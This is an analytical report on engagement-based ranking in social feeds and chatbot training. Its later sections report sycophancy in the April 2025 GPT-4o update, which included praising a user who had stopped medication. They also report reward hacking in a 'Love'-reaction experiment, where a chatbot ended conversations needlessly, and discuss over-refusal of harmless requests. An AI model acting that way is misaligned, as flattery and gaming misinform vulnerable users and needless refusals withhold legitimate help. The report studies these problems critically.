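Facebook's 2018 overhaul of its main feed is the best-documented case because internal documents leaked. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report, describes the points Facebook used to measure "meaningful social interactions", or MSI. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers,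 and organised the feed to maximise MSI.

Mark Zuckerberg said the change would improve users' well-being, because research suggested that passively watching videos was worse for people than talking to friends. He expected time on Facebook to fall, and it did. The documents also show a business motive. Comments, likes and reshares had declined through 2017, and employees feared that users might eventually leave. In tests in August 2018, the new ranking slowed the decline in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day.

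Facebook surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which interactions they found meaningful and used the answers to adjust its weights, according to a company document described by KVIA. People said that who they interacted with mattered more than the type of interaction, which supports the multipliers for friends better than it supports counting a comment as 30 likes. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that Facebook gave emoji reactions five points because they signalled a stronger emotional response than a like, so an angry face counted as much as a heart.

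A hostile comment could also score as much as a friendly one. One BuzzFeed post, "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", drew 16,000 comments, many of them from people attacking BuzzFeed for publishing it. If all of these counted as significant, they added 480,000 points before any multipliers, the same as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". His site had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018, so he had an interest in blaming the algorithm, but Facebook's data scientists reached much the same conclusion.

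The weights also changed what people posted. One Polish party's social media team told Facebook's researchers that the new ranking had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Parties may have a motive to blame Facebook for their own tone, but the researchers heard similar complaints from Spain, Taiwan and India. Facebook's predictions could have stayed perfectly calibrated throughout, because a model can learn to predict comments on angrier posts just as well.

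### Safety changes and their engagement cost

Facebook's data scientists looked for ways to limit the damage. Part of the formula, "downstream MSI", raised a post's score if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would share or comment on it. In early tests, reducing this part for civic and health posts reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made the change for those categories in spring 2020.

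Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on the problem, then proposed to Zuckerberg that Facebook extend the change to other posts. In an April 2020 memo on the meeting, she wrote that he was open to testing it, but that "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." If her account of his position is accurate, Facebook applied something like the revenue guardrail that Meta later set for its fraud team, except that it limited lost engagement instead of lost revenue and gave no figure for "material". Facebook also judged a correction to MSI partly by how much MSI would fall. Because MSI counts hostile comments as successes, a correction meant to reduce them will naturally score badly.

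In August 2021 Facebook said it was expanding tests that put less emphasis on how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, a vice president of engineering, said the company had decided that the downsides of engagement measures outweighed the benefits for sensitive subjects. He also argued that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, which is why Facebook employed a team to reduce the harm. Andy Stone, a spokesman, said that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing long before Facebook existed. Another spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said in a report carried by Canal Meio that Facebook had tested several versions before launch and kept refining the formula in response to research and user feedback.

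### TikTok's heated videos

TikTok employees could bypass the ranking for individual videos. According to an internal document obtained by Forbes and summarised in The Media Leader's *TikTok accused of undisclosed post-boosting*, "heating" meant pushing a chosen video into users' feeds until it reached a target number of views. Heated videos accounted for about 1–2% of daily views, and TikTok reportedly used the practice to attract brands and creators without disclosing it.

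TikTok confirmed that some US employees could promote videos, and said the aim was to introduce celebrities and new creators and to make feeds more varied. Its spokesperson, quoted in techyes.pages.dev's *Tiktok heating view boosts creators businesses*, said TikTok heated only 0.002% of videos in its main feed. Both figures could be right, but together they imply that a heated video got 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average one.

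According to Gizmodo, the approved reasons for heating included promoting relevant videos that the algorithm had missed, which corrects the model, and attracting influencers, which serves the business. Some employees also heated their own or their spouses' accounts, against company policy. A brand could not tell from a heated video's view count why it had been heated, or that it had been heated at all.

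### What X has published

X, formerly Twitter, has released more of its ranking code than any other large social network. The 2023 release included a table of weights. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from New York University's research centre CSMaP, reports that a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author responded to was worth 75. X soon changed the table. In January 2026 it published new code but withheld the weights "for security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that such releases give a "pretense" of transparency because outsiders cannot use them for an audit (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026).

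X made a much larger release in August 2026, in the middle of the month according to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, and this time included the weights. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said in remarks quoted by Slashdot that people could run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code, the system makes about sixty predictions for each post. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20, and reporting the post −234.

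The weights multiply the predicted chance that a particular viewer will act, so the many users who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes were wrong. Reports are so rare that their weight has to be large to have any effect. A 10% chance of a like adds 0.05 to a post's score, and a roughly 1 in 4,700 chance of a report cancels that.

The system also adjusts the score after adding it up. For example, it multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75, and progressively marks down further posts by the same author. It boosts some posts from small accounts that few people have seen. If two people follow each other, the reply weight on their original posts rises from 5 to 20, so a 2% chance of a reply adds 0.4 instead of 0.1. The code shows that X wants more conversation between people who know each other, but not whether this is because users enjoy it or because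 they come back more often.

Published weights go out of date quickly and can mislead when read one at a time. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, another AI-assisted reading, records that the penalty for a predicted "not interested" click rose from 43.2 in August to 55.72 by about the start of December. That is a 29% increase relative to the weight on replies between mutual followers, which was still 20. But the weight on likes had reached 0.708. If it was 0.5 when the penalty was 43.2, the penalty fell relative to likes, from the equivalent of about 86 likes to about 79.

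Mick also found labels for posts that fish for replies. According to X's description, predicted replies to such posts do not count towards their ranking, which would be a sensible fix for a weight that people had learned to exploit. But one of the switches that control this fix is missing from the public code, so outsiders cannot confirm that X has turned it on.

### Comparing feeds by experiment

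Outsiders can also study a feed's effects without knowing its weights. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm chose for each of them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more anger than the recent tweets, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how much the ratings vary). They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 each. Users said they wanted to see the algorithm's tweets slightly more than the recent ones overall, by 0.06, but wanted its political tweets less, by 0.18. Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so time spent is evidently a poor guide to how much people value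 its political tweets.

Milli and colleagues then re-ranked the tweets collected for each user, about twenty, by whether the user had said they wanted to see more like them. The top ten were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, mostly because they included fewer tweets from the other side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. A company that replaced engagement with survey answers might therefore give people a more pleasant feed that agreed with them more. The re-ranking could only use tweets already collected, half of them chosen by the algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts could well get a different result.

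In a longer experiment, Germain Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active X users in the United States to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in 2023, according to Nature Asia (2026). *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) reports that users who moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more engaged and adopted more conservative political opinions, but the reverse move had no comparable effect. Neither move changed how people felt about the opposing party. The ranked feed had led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the ranked feed was switched off.

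Some of a ranking's effect may therefore remain after the ranking is removed, so removing it may not measure the full effect. This may help explain why experiments that moved Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election found no detectable change in political attitudes, although Meta was also making temporary ranking changes at the time.

The largest recent experiment, reported in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), used a browser extension to test five alternatives to the existing rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to either the normal feeds or one of the new rankings for six months around the 2024 US election. Some of the new rankings favoured posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and others added reliable news or posts likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats.

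Together the new rankings narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. This is a small change, but it equals about two and a half years of the gap's long-run growth in the United States. Active time fell by 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 on Reddit, and rose by 19 on X. Users reported slightly worse experiences with the new feeds, and the researchers found no effect on well-being or knowledge of the news.

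These results weaken the assumption that making a feed less divisive must greatly reduce engagement. They don't settle the question, because the extension worked only on desktop computers, not in the phone apps, and a platform with billions of users might consider 22 seconds a material loss. Still, Facebook could have run such a test itself in 2020 and published the size of the trade-off that worried Zuckerberg.

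### The case for engagement

The platforms' best argument is that people's behaviour is some evidence of what they value, and that platforms have far more data on behaviour than on opinions. Few users fill in surveys, but almost all of them scroll past some posts and stop at others. Users' slight overall preference for Twitter's ranked feed supports this argument, as does YouTube's experience with misleading titles, where viewing time was a better signal than clicks.

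Weights can also protect users. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* welcomed the large negative weight on "not interested" clicks in the 2023 formula because it lets people improve their feeds by indicating what they dislike. That is a good reason to keep such weights, but they work only if people use the buttons. Someone angered by a post may instead write a furious reply, which the system counts as a positive signal.

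A company could check whether its weights serve users by regularly asking a random sample of them what they think of their feeds. Facebook did this in the summer of 2018 and found that many people thought their feeds had got worse, around the time its tests showed more people using the site each day. When the two measures disagree, a company has to decide which one to follow, and collecting more data on clicks won't settle the choice. Another option is to let users choose. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) introduces MySky, a feed for the social network Bluesky that people can inspect and change.

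### The 2026 verdict on addictive design

Courts have started to consider whether companies are liable for pursuing engagement. In 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman's health by designing their services to be addictive. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports that the jury concluded Meta had designed its platforms to hook young users without concern for their well-being.

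In June, the judge refused the companies' request to overturn the verdict, as MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reports. Meta appealed in July, and ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that YouTube appealed days later. The verdict is about the design of whole services, so it does not establish that a particular ranking weight or a goal for time spent caused the woman's illness.

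The verdict could still affect how companies choose their weights. An A/B test that counts only returning users ignores harm to them, and damages would give companies a financial reason to consider it. Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* puts the award at $6 million, which is negligible for companies of this size unless many other plaintiffs win too. Meta has also agreed with nearly all the state attorneys general to introduce new features and settings for teenagers. DiResta and Kramer contrast this with Meta's years of saying that making its apps much safer would break its products. But the agreement is about teenagers, so it is weak evidence of what Meta would lose by changing the ranking for adults.

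## Chatbots: training on approval and return visits

A social network can change the weights in its feed one day and change them back the next, because the weights are separate from the posts they rank. A chatbot's developer uses similar weights during training, and they shape what the chatbot writes, so a developer that dislikes the result usually has to retrain the model or go back to an earlier version.

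### How the weights get into the model

Developers usually train a chatbot in three stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a very large amount of text. In the second stage, called supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. Finally, the developer scores the model's own answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Many of the scores come from reward models, which predict, for example, whether an expert would find an answer correct or whether a user would click the thumbs-up button. An answer's total score is a weighted sum of these scores, like a post's score in a feed.

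Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for predicted thumbs-up, and a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality has a weight of 1 and thumbs-up has a weight of w, the totals are

candid: 0.8 + 0.5w

flattering: 0.6 + 0.9w

The flattering answer is 0.2 behind on quality and 0.4 ahead on thumbs-up, so it wins once w is above 0.5.

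Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. At a thumbs-up weight of 0.3, the candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one, at 0.95 to 0.87. Suppose another team wants to reward warmth, also with a weight of 0.3, and the candid answer again scores 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If the team tests its change without the thumbs-up reward, the candid answer leads by the same margin. With both rewards in place, the flattering answer leads by 1.14 to 1.10.

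Training can also magnify a small difference in scores. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, studied flattery using a common training method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and the method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the standard deviation. With two answers, the higher-scoring one gets +1 and the other gets −1, whether their scores differ by 0.04 or 0.4. A weight slightly above the tipping point can therefore push the model towards flattery about as hard as a much larger one.

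Caplin and colleagues could remove a known weight from their pneumonia scores by inverting a formula. There is no such formula for recovering the candid paragraph that a model would have written instead of a flattering one.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it flattered them absurdly. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it had potential. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes a more worrying case, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT praised the user for speaking the truth. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for this tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

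OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI was already using several rewards that took account of whether answers were correct, helpful and safe and whether users liked them. The update also changed the chatbot's memory and used more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This resembles the warmth example, except that OpenAI has not published its weights.

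Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, although it had published guidelines instructing the model to avoid it. The company released the update because of the positive signals from users and later said this was the wrong decision.

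OpenAI employees gave a more detailed account in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former staff. OpenAI had narrowed many candidate versions down to a handful for A/B testing. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, users' return rate had become an important measure for the team that ran ChatGPT.

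The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for the chatbot's tone, also tried HH. One member said the team found it too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user in exaggerated terms. According to three employees, the team set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI released HH despite the team's concerns.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. Both accounts could be accurate if the team used the word on Slack but not in its formal review. Still, a discussion channel about sycophancy suggests a much more specific concern than a feeling that something was off. OpenAI doesn't mention that HH brought people back more often, so the four employees are the only source for that finding.

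If those employees are right, user approval influenced the update twice, first through the reward for thumbs-up clicks and then through the choice of which candidate to release. If flattery makes people more likely to come back, a company that picks the candidate with the most return visits will tend to pick a flattering one, even if none of the candidates was trained on thumbs-up data. Neither account shows that return visits were part of the reward.

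Users liked HH in the test but hated it after its release, possibly for two reasons. One commentator quoted by Fortune suggested that a flattering answer probably wins a side-by-side comparison, but that people get sick of flattery when it is everywhere. Also, the test measured the average reaction of a sample of users, while many of the complaints came from OpenAI's most vocal users.

### The rollback

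Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model reads before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this version was a March update called GG, which OpenAI kept because it was better at mathematics, science and coding than older versions. But GG was one of the "last couple of" updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just described as too sycophantic.

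This complicates OpenAI's explanation. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, understood the April update to be the first in which the company used thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward. If he was right, that reward can help explain why HH was worse than GG, but something else must have made GG sycophantic.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That would help only if it measured satisfaction well. Daily return visits are an obvious longer-term measure, but HH did well on them. It would be more useful to ask people a month later whether the chatbot's advice had turned out to be good, although few would answer.

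OpenAI made more specific promises in its fuller account. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some users try updates early and to publish each update's known limitations. The promise about blocking launches is probably the most important, because the Model Behavior team's judgement could then override a good result on return visits.

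### User signals and the daily-user goal

One possible explanation for GG is that OpenAI had been training GPT-4o on users' preferences for much longer. The Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025) reports that an internal shift towards user feedback had helped make the model sycophantic. A person who worked on the model described the resulting increase in daily users as a "wow" bump.

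The fuller text, which Low (2025) reposted in *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*, describes a method called LUPO ("local user preference optimization"). ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on data distilled from their choices. People who worked on GPT-4o said early versions trained heavily on this data showed little improvement on internal tests of science or reasoning. These versions did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare two models' answers and vote for one. Some staff warned that overusing the data could make the model unsafe, but engineers kept relying on it for later updates.

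OpenAI told the Journal that it had since changed its training to keep user feedback from having too much influence. A spokeswoman said it balanced this feedback with expert review, safety systems and extensive testing. GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August 2025, was less validating. Stanford psychiatrists working with the advocacy group Common Sense Media compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. But many users thought GPT-5 was cold, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

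Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025) reports that making ChatGPT less sycophantic also reduced engagement. Its author discloses that his partner works at Anthropic, an OpenAI competitor. ChatGPT's usage had levelled off since the summer, but Google's Gemini was growing quickly at the same time, so the trend alone cannot show how much usage OpenAI lost by reducing flattery.

In October 2025, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". According to four employees with access to the company's Slack messages, he wrote that OpenAI faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen and that the safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company pays attention to whether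 users return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

A goal of 5% more daily users doesn't have to lead to flattery, since a faster chatbot or a better image generator could also attract people. A memo Altman wrote in December is better evidence of a link to training. He asked staff to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals" and said it should top rankings such as LM Arena. Altman didn't specify in the memo how much weight those signals should have, and he believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of the approach.

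Another OpenAI executive, Mark Chen, had described a more cautious policy that August. According to TBPN Digest's interview summary, *Mark Chen on GPT-5's reasoning leap, tool use* (2025), he said the company treated optimising for daily active users as a risk, not a goal. His statement is compatible with Turley's memo if OpenAI wanted more daily users but kept that number out of the training reward. An interview summary is weak evidence of that separation, which would have to be checked in the rewards and weights themselves.

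OpenAI has since given users more control over the chatbot's tone. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that the company considered feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth when it developed GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users of those models could choose a style such as "friendly" and adjust the warmth. The company announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, when 0.1% of users still used it daily. Users can see a warmth setting, unlike a weight in training, but those vulnerable to flattery may well choose more warmth.

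### An experiment with "Love" reactions

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a more controlled test of the same kind of reward in a chatbot used by the public. A reward model predicted whether users would leave a "Love" reaction on an answer. The researchers trained three versions of the chatbot, giving this prediction no weight, moderate weight or high weight. They randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which received at least a million prompts.

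The versions with more weight on the prediction received more Love reactions. The researchers read samples of the answers and found that the reward mainly affected the chatbot's personality. But at the highest weight, the chatbot began to end conversations unnecessarily. The researchers called this reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing what the score was supposed to measure.

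OpenAI's testers thought HH had the opposite fault and did too much to keep people talking. Rewarding approval doesn't necessarily increase engagement, and could even reduce it if the chatbot ends conversations too early. Flattery therefore doesn't prove that a developer rewarded time spent, and a developer that avoids that reward may still produce a chatbot that flatters users.

### What flattery does to users

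Flattery is harmful partly because it makes answers less accurate. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) compares models before and after they were trained to sound warmer. Their error rate rose by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when the user had stated a belief. A company that asks only for a friendlier tone could therefore make its model less accurate without intending to reward agreement.

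The evidence about users' mental health is less conclusive. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. OpenAI analysed a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release and estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Neither figure shows how many of these people would have become ill anyway, and OpenAI says the extent to which AI causes such problems is unsettled.

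Before the April update, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had studied users' emotional well-being by surveying more than 4,000 users and asking another 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, because lonely or distressed people may have used it more. But the finding is a good reason not to treat frequent return visits as proof that the chatbot is helping.

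Some OpenAI staff had worried about this years earlier. In 2020 they debated whether to let Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, keep using OpenAI's technology, and the two companies later stopped working together. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, said that training chatbots to keep people coming back carried risks and that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

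### Do people simply prefer agreement?

Growth goals may not be needed to explain sycophancy. If people generally prefer answers that agree with them, training a chatbot on anyone's judgements will make it sycophantic.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who work at Meta, tested this on three public datasets in which people chose between pairs of answers. They used an automated grader to rate which answer in each pair was more validating. The table shows how often people preferred the more validating answer minus how often they preferred the less validating one, in percentage points.

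| Collection | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

People preferred agreement, but only slightly. In many pairs the two answers were equally validating. When they differed, the crowdworkers chose the more validating one about 59% of the time. Much of the preference was reasonable, since an answer should agree with a user who has the facts right.

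The result depended heavily on who was choosing. When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, visitors to Chatbot Arena clearly favoured validation, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the answer that validated less. Chatbot Arena, since renamed LM Arena, is the site whose ranking Altman wanted ChatGPT to lead. A developer that trains for success there may therefore learn from people who reward flattery even when the user's claim is invalid. The three groups also saw different questions, so their tastes may not explain the whole difference.

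The same researchers tested whether a developer could make a model sycophantic by accident. They asked an AI model to write scoring instructions for 20 desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. Some of the instructions rewarded agreement anyway. For example, those for social harmony favoured answers that avoided contentious corrections even when the user was wrong. The researchers then used GRPO to train copies of a small model, some with instructions that favoured a quality and others with instructions that favoured its opposite.

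After 1,000 training steps, the models trained to show the qualities agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for the models trained towards the opposites and 37.9% for a neutral version. The three-point gap between the qualities and their opposites had grown steadily from 0.3 points after ten steps, and it was in the same direction for all 20 qualities. The researchers had chosen qualities likely to cause problems. When they tested 20 random ones, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. The experiment shows that well-meant instructions can cause sycophancy, but not that they usually do.

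Other work finds that much of the sycophancy appears before preference training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three small models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training, which gave nine comparisons. After supervised fine-tuning, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they would have after preference training. Preference training increased the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

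On a test of personal advice, for example, one model scored 53% after learning to predict text, 84% after imitating example answers and 88% after preference training. But other AI models that had already gone through preference training had written many of the example answers, so some of the model's tendency to agree may have come indirectly from that earlier training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not trace this influence.

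Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, help explain why studies disagree about the origin of sycophancy. They asked 13 versions of open models multiple-choice questions and measured how much a user's suggestion reduced the model's preference for its own answer. If a model gives the correct option a probability of 80% and a wrong one 10%, the log-odds in favour of the correct option are ln 8, or about 2.1. If a user then suggests the wrong option and this lowers the log-odds by 1.5, the model keeps its answer. The same reduction would change the answer of a model that started at 50% and 25%, because its log-odds are only ln 2, or about 0.7. Like the lender's offset, the suggestion changes the decision only if the case was already close enough.

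Yao and colleagues found that even models trained only to predict text gave way to suggestions, and gave more weight to a suggestion from a professor than to one from an unreliable source. But those models mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. Every version with further training abandoned correct answers more often than the model it came from. Further training therefore seems to teach models to back down in conversation, while some deference to other people's claims comes from ordinary text.

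These experiments make it hard to argue that growth goals created sycophancy. But none of them reproduces what OpenAI did in April 2025, when it added a reward based on live users' feedback to a commercial chatbot's training, then used users' reactions to help choose which version to release. Growth goals can affect whose approval a developer uses, how much weight that approval gets and which version the developer releases. For HH, there is better evidence that a business measure affected the choice of version than that it affected the reward. OpenAI had an ordinary reason to add the thumbs data, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

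OpenAI could provide much better evidence. It says it often tests small changes to training separately before combining them. It could run the same sycophancy test on versions with and without the thumbs-up reward, which would show the effect of that reward. It could also run the test on HH and the candidates HH beat, which would show whether choosing by user reactions had favoured flattery. Its published account contains no such results.

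State investigators may obtain some of the relevant records. In June 2026 a coalition of 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed OpenAI about sycophancy, user retention and other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). In Bloomberg's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026), a company spokesperson said OpenAI was cooperating and took the states' concerns seriously.

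Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety. The states also cite its models' sycophancy as evidence that it tried to increase engagement and make users dependent. These allegations are untested. Sycophantic answers are weak evidence of a company's motive, because models with no users to retain give them too. Records of why OpenAI chose its reward weights and who approved HH despite the Model Behavior team's concerns would be much stronger evidence.

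## Chatbots: how often to refuse

A chatbot's developer also has to decide how often the chatbot should refuse requests. Refusing a harmless request annoys the customer, but answering a harmful one may hurt someone else. Flattery comes mostly from training, whereas a developer can set part of the refusal rate outside the model and change it within an hour.

Researchers call the refusal of harmless requests over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. A cautious chatbot may refuse it because it looks like a question about killing a snake. Training a model to refuse more harmful requests can also make it refuse more harmless ones that resemble them.

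### Where developers set the refusal rate

Developers train some refusals into a model by rewarding it for declining harmful requests and answering harmless ones. In 2023, Meta published an unusually explicit version of this method for Llama 2, a family of chatbot models. It trained one reward model to score an answer's helpfulness and another to score its safety. Training used only the safety score if Meta had marked the prompt as risky or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise, it used only the helpfulness score.

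On harmless prompts, *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) averages a helpfulness score with a score from an AI judge that penalises refusals. A high score on one measure can therefore make up for a low score on the other, which Llama 2's cut-off was designed to prevent.

Many developers also run a classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that estimates whether a request or an answer is harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system blocks the answer. Developers can adjust the threshold by changing one number, but they usually have to retrain the classifier to teach it to recognise something new. An exception is OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which reads and applies a written policy, so editing the policy can change its decisions at once. OpenAI's *Technical report* on the model acknowledges that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labelled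 examples can still be more accurate.

A developer can use the system prompt to tell the model to be more or less cautious. The developer can also use a router to send sensitive requests to another model, which may be weaker or more careful. The user still gets an answer, so the developer may not count this as a refusal.

| Where the rate is set | What the developer changes | Likely time needed |
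|---|---|---|
| Trained behaviour | The model itself | Weeks or months |
| Classifier | Its rules and training data | Weeks |
| Classifier threshold | One number | Under an hour |
| System prompt | A few sentences | Under an hour |
| Router | Which requests go to which model | Under an hour, if the other model is already running |

These times don't include testing, which a careful developer would do before any of the changes. Developers also combine the methods. According to NeuralTrust, a company that sells AI security products, refusal training is only one layer of protection in OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Other layers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and check conversations for dangerous biology or hacking. A user who gets a refusal generally can't tell which layer caused it.

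### Two ways to get fewer refusals

Suppose a chatbot receives one million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. To flag fewer harmless requests, the developer could loosen the threshold or train a better classifier that still catches 90% of the harmful ones.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | All refusals | Harmful requests answered |
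|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 900 | 9,990 | 10,890 | 100 |
| Looser threshold (75%, 0.2%) | 750 | 1,998 | 2,748 | 250 |
| Better classifier (90%, 0.2%) | 900 | 1,998 | 2,898 | 100 |

Either change cuts refusals by about three quarters, so a developer could truthfully announce the same improvement for users. But the looser threshold lets 150 more harmful requests through. An outsider who sees only the number of refusals cannot tell which change the developer made.

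The original classifier wrongly refuses 1% of harmless requests, but harmless requests are so much more common than harmful ones that about 92% of its refusals are mistakes. Loosening the threshold is attractive because it lets through 7,992 more harmless requests and 150 more harmful ones, or about 53 harmless requests for each harmful one. That is worthwhile if the harmful requests are for insults, but very dangerous if they are for help with a biological weapon.

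Under the general threshold formula, if answering a harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the developer should refuse whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 0.1%. In the example, the average request has about that chance of being harmful, so the chatbot would have to refuse anything more suspicious than average.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic, which develops the Claude chatbots, came close to this for biology in June 2026, when it released one model under two names. Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted organisations. Fable 5, the version for everyone else, had extra classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead and the system told the user. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports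 that this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

The average doesn't show how widely the rate varies between users. A novelist might never see a fallback, while a biologist might see one in nearly every session. The rate per session is also higher than the rate per request. If a classifier flags 1% of requests at random, about 5% of sessions with five requests will include a flag.

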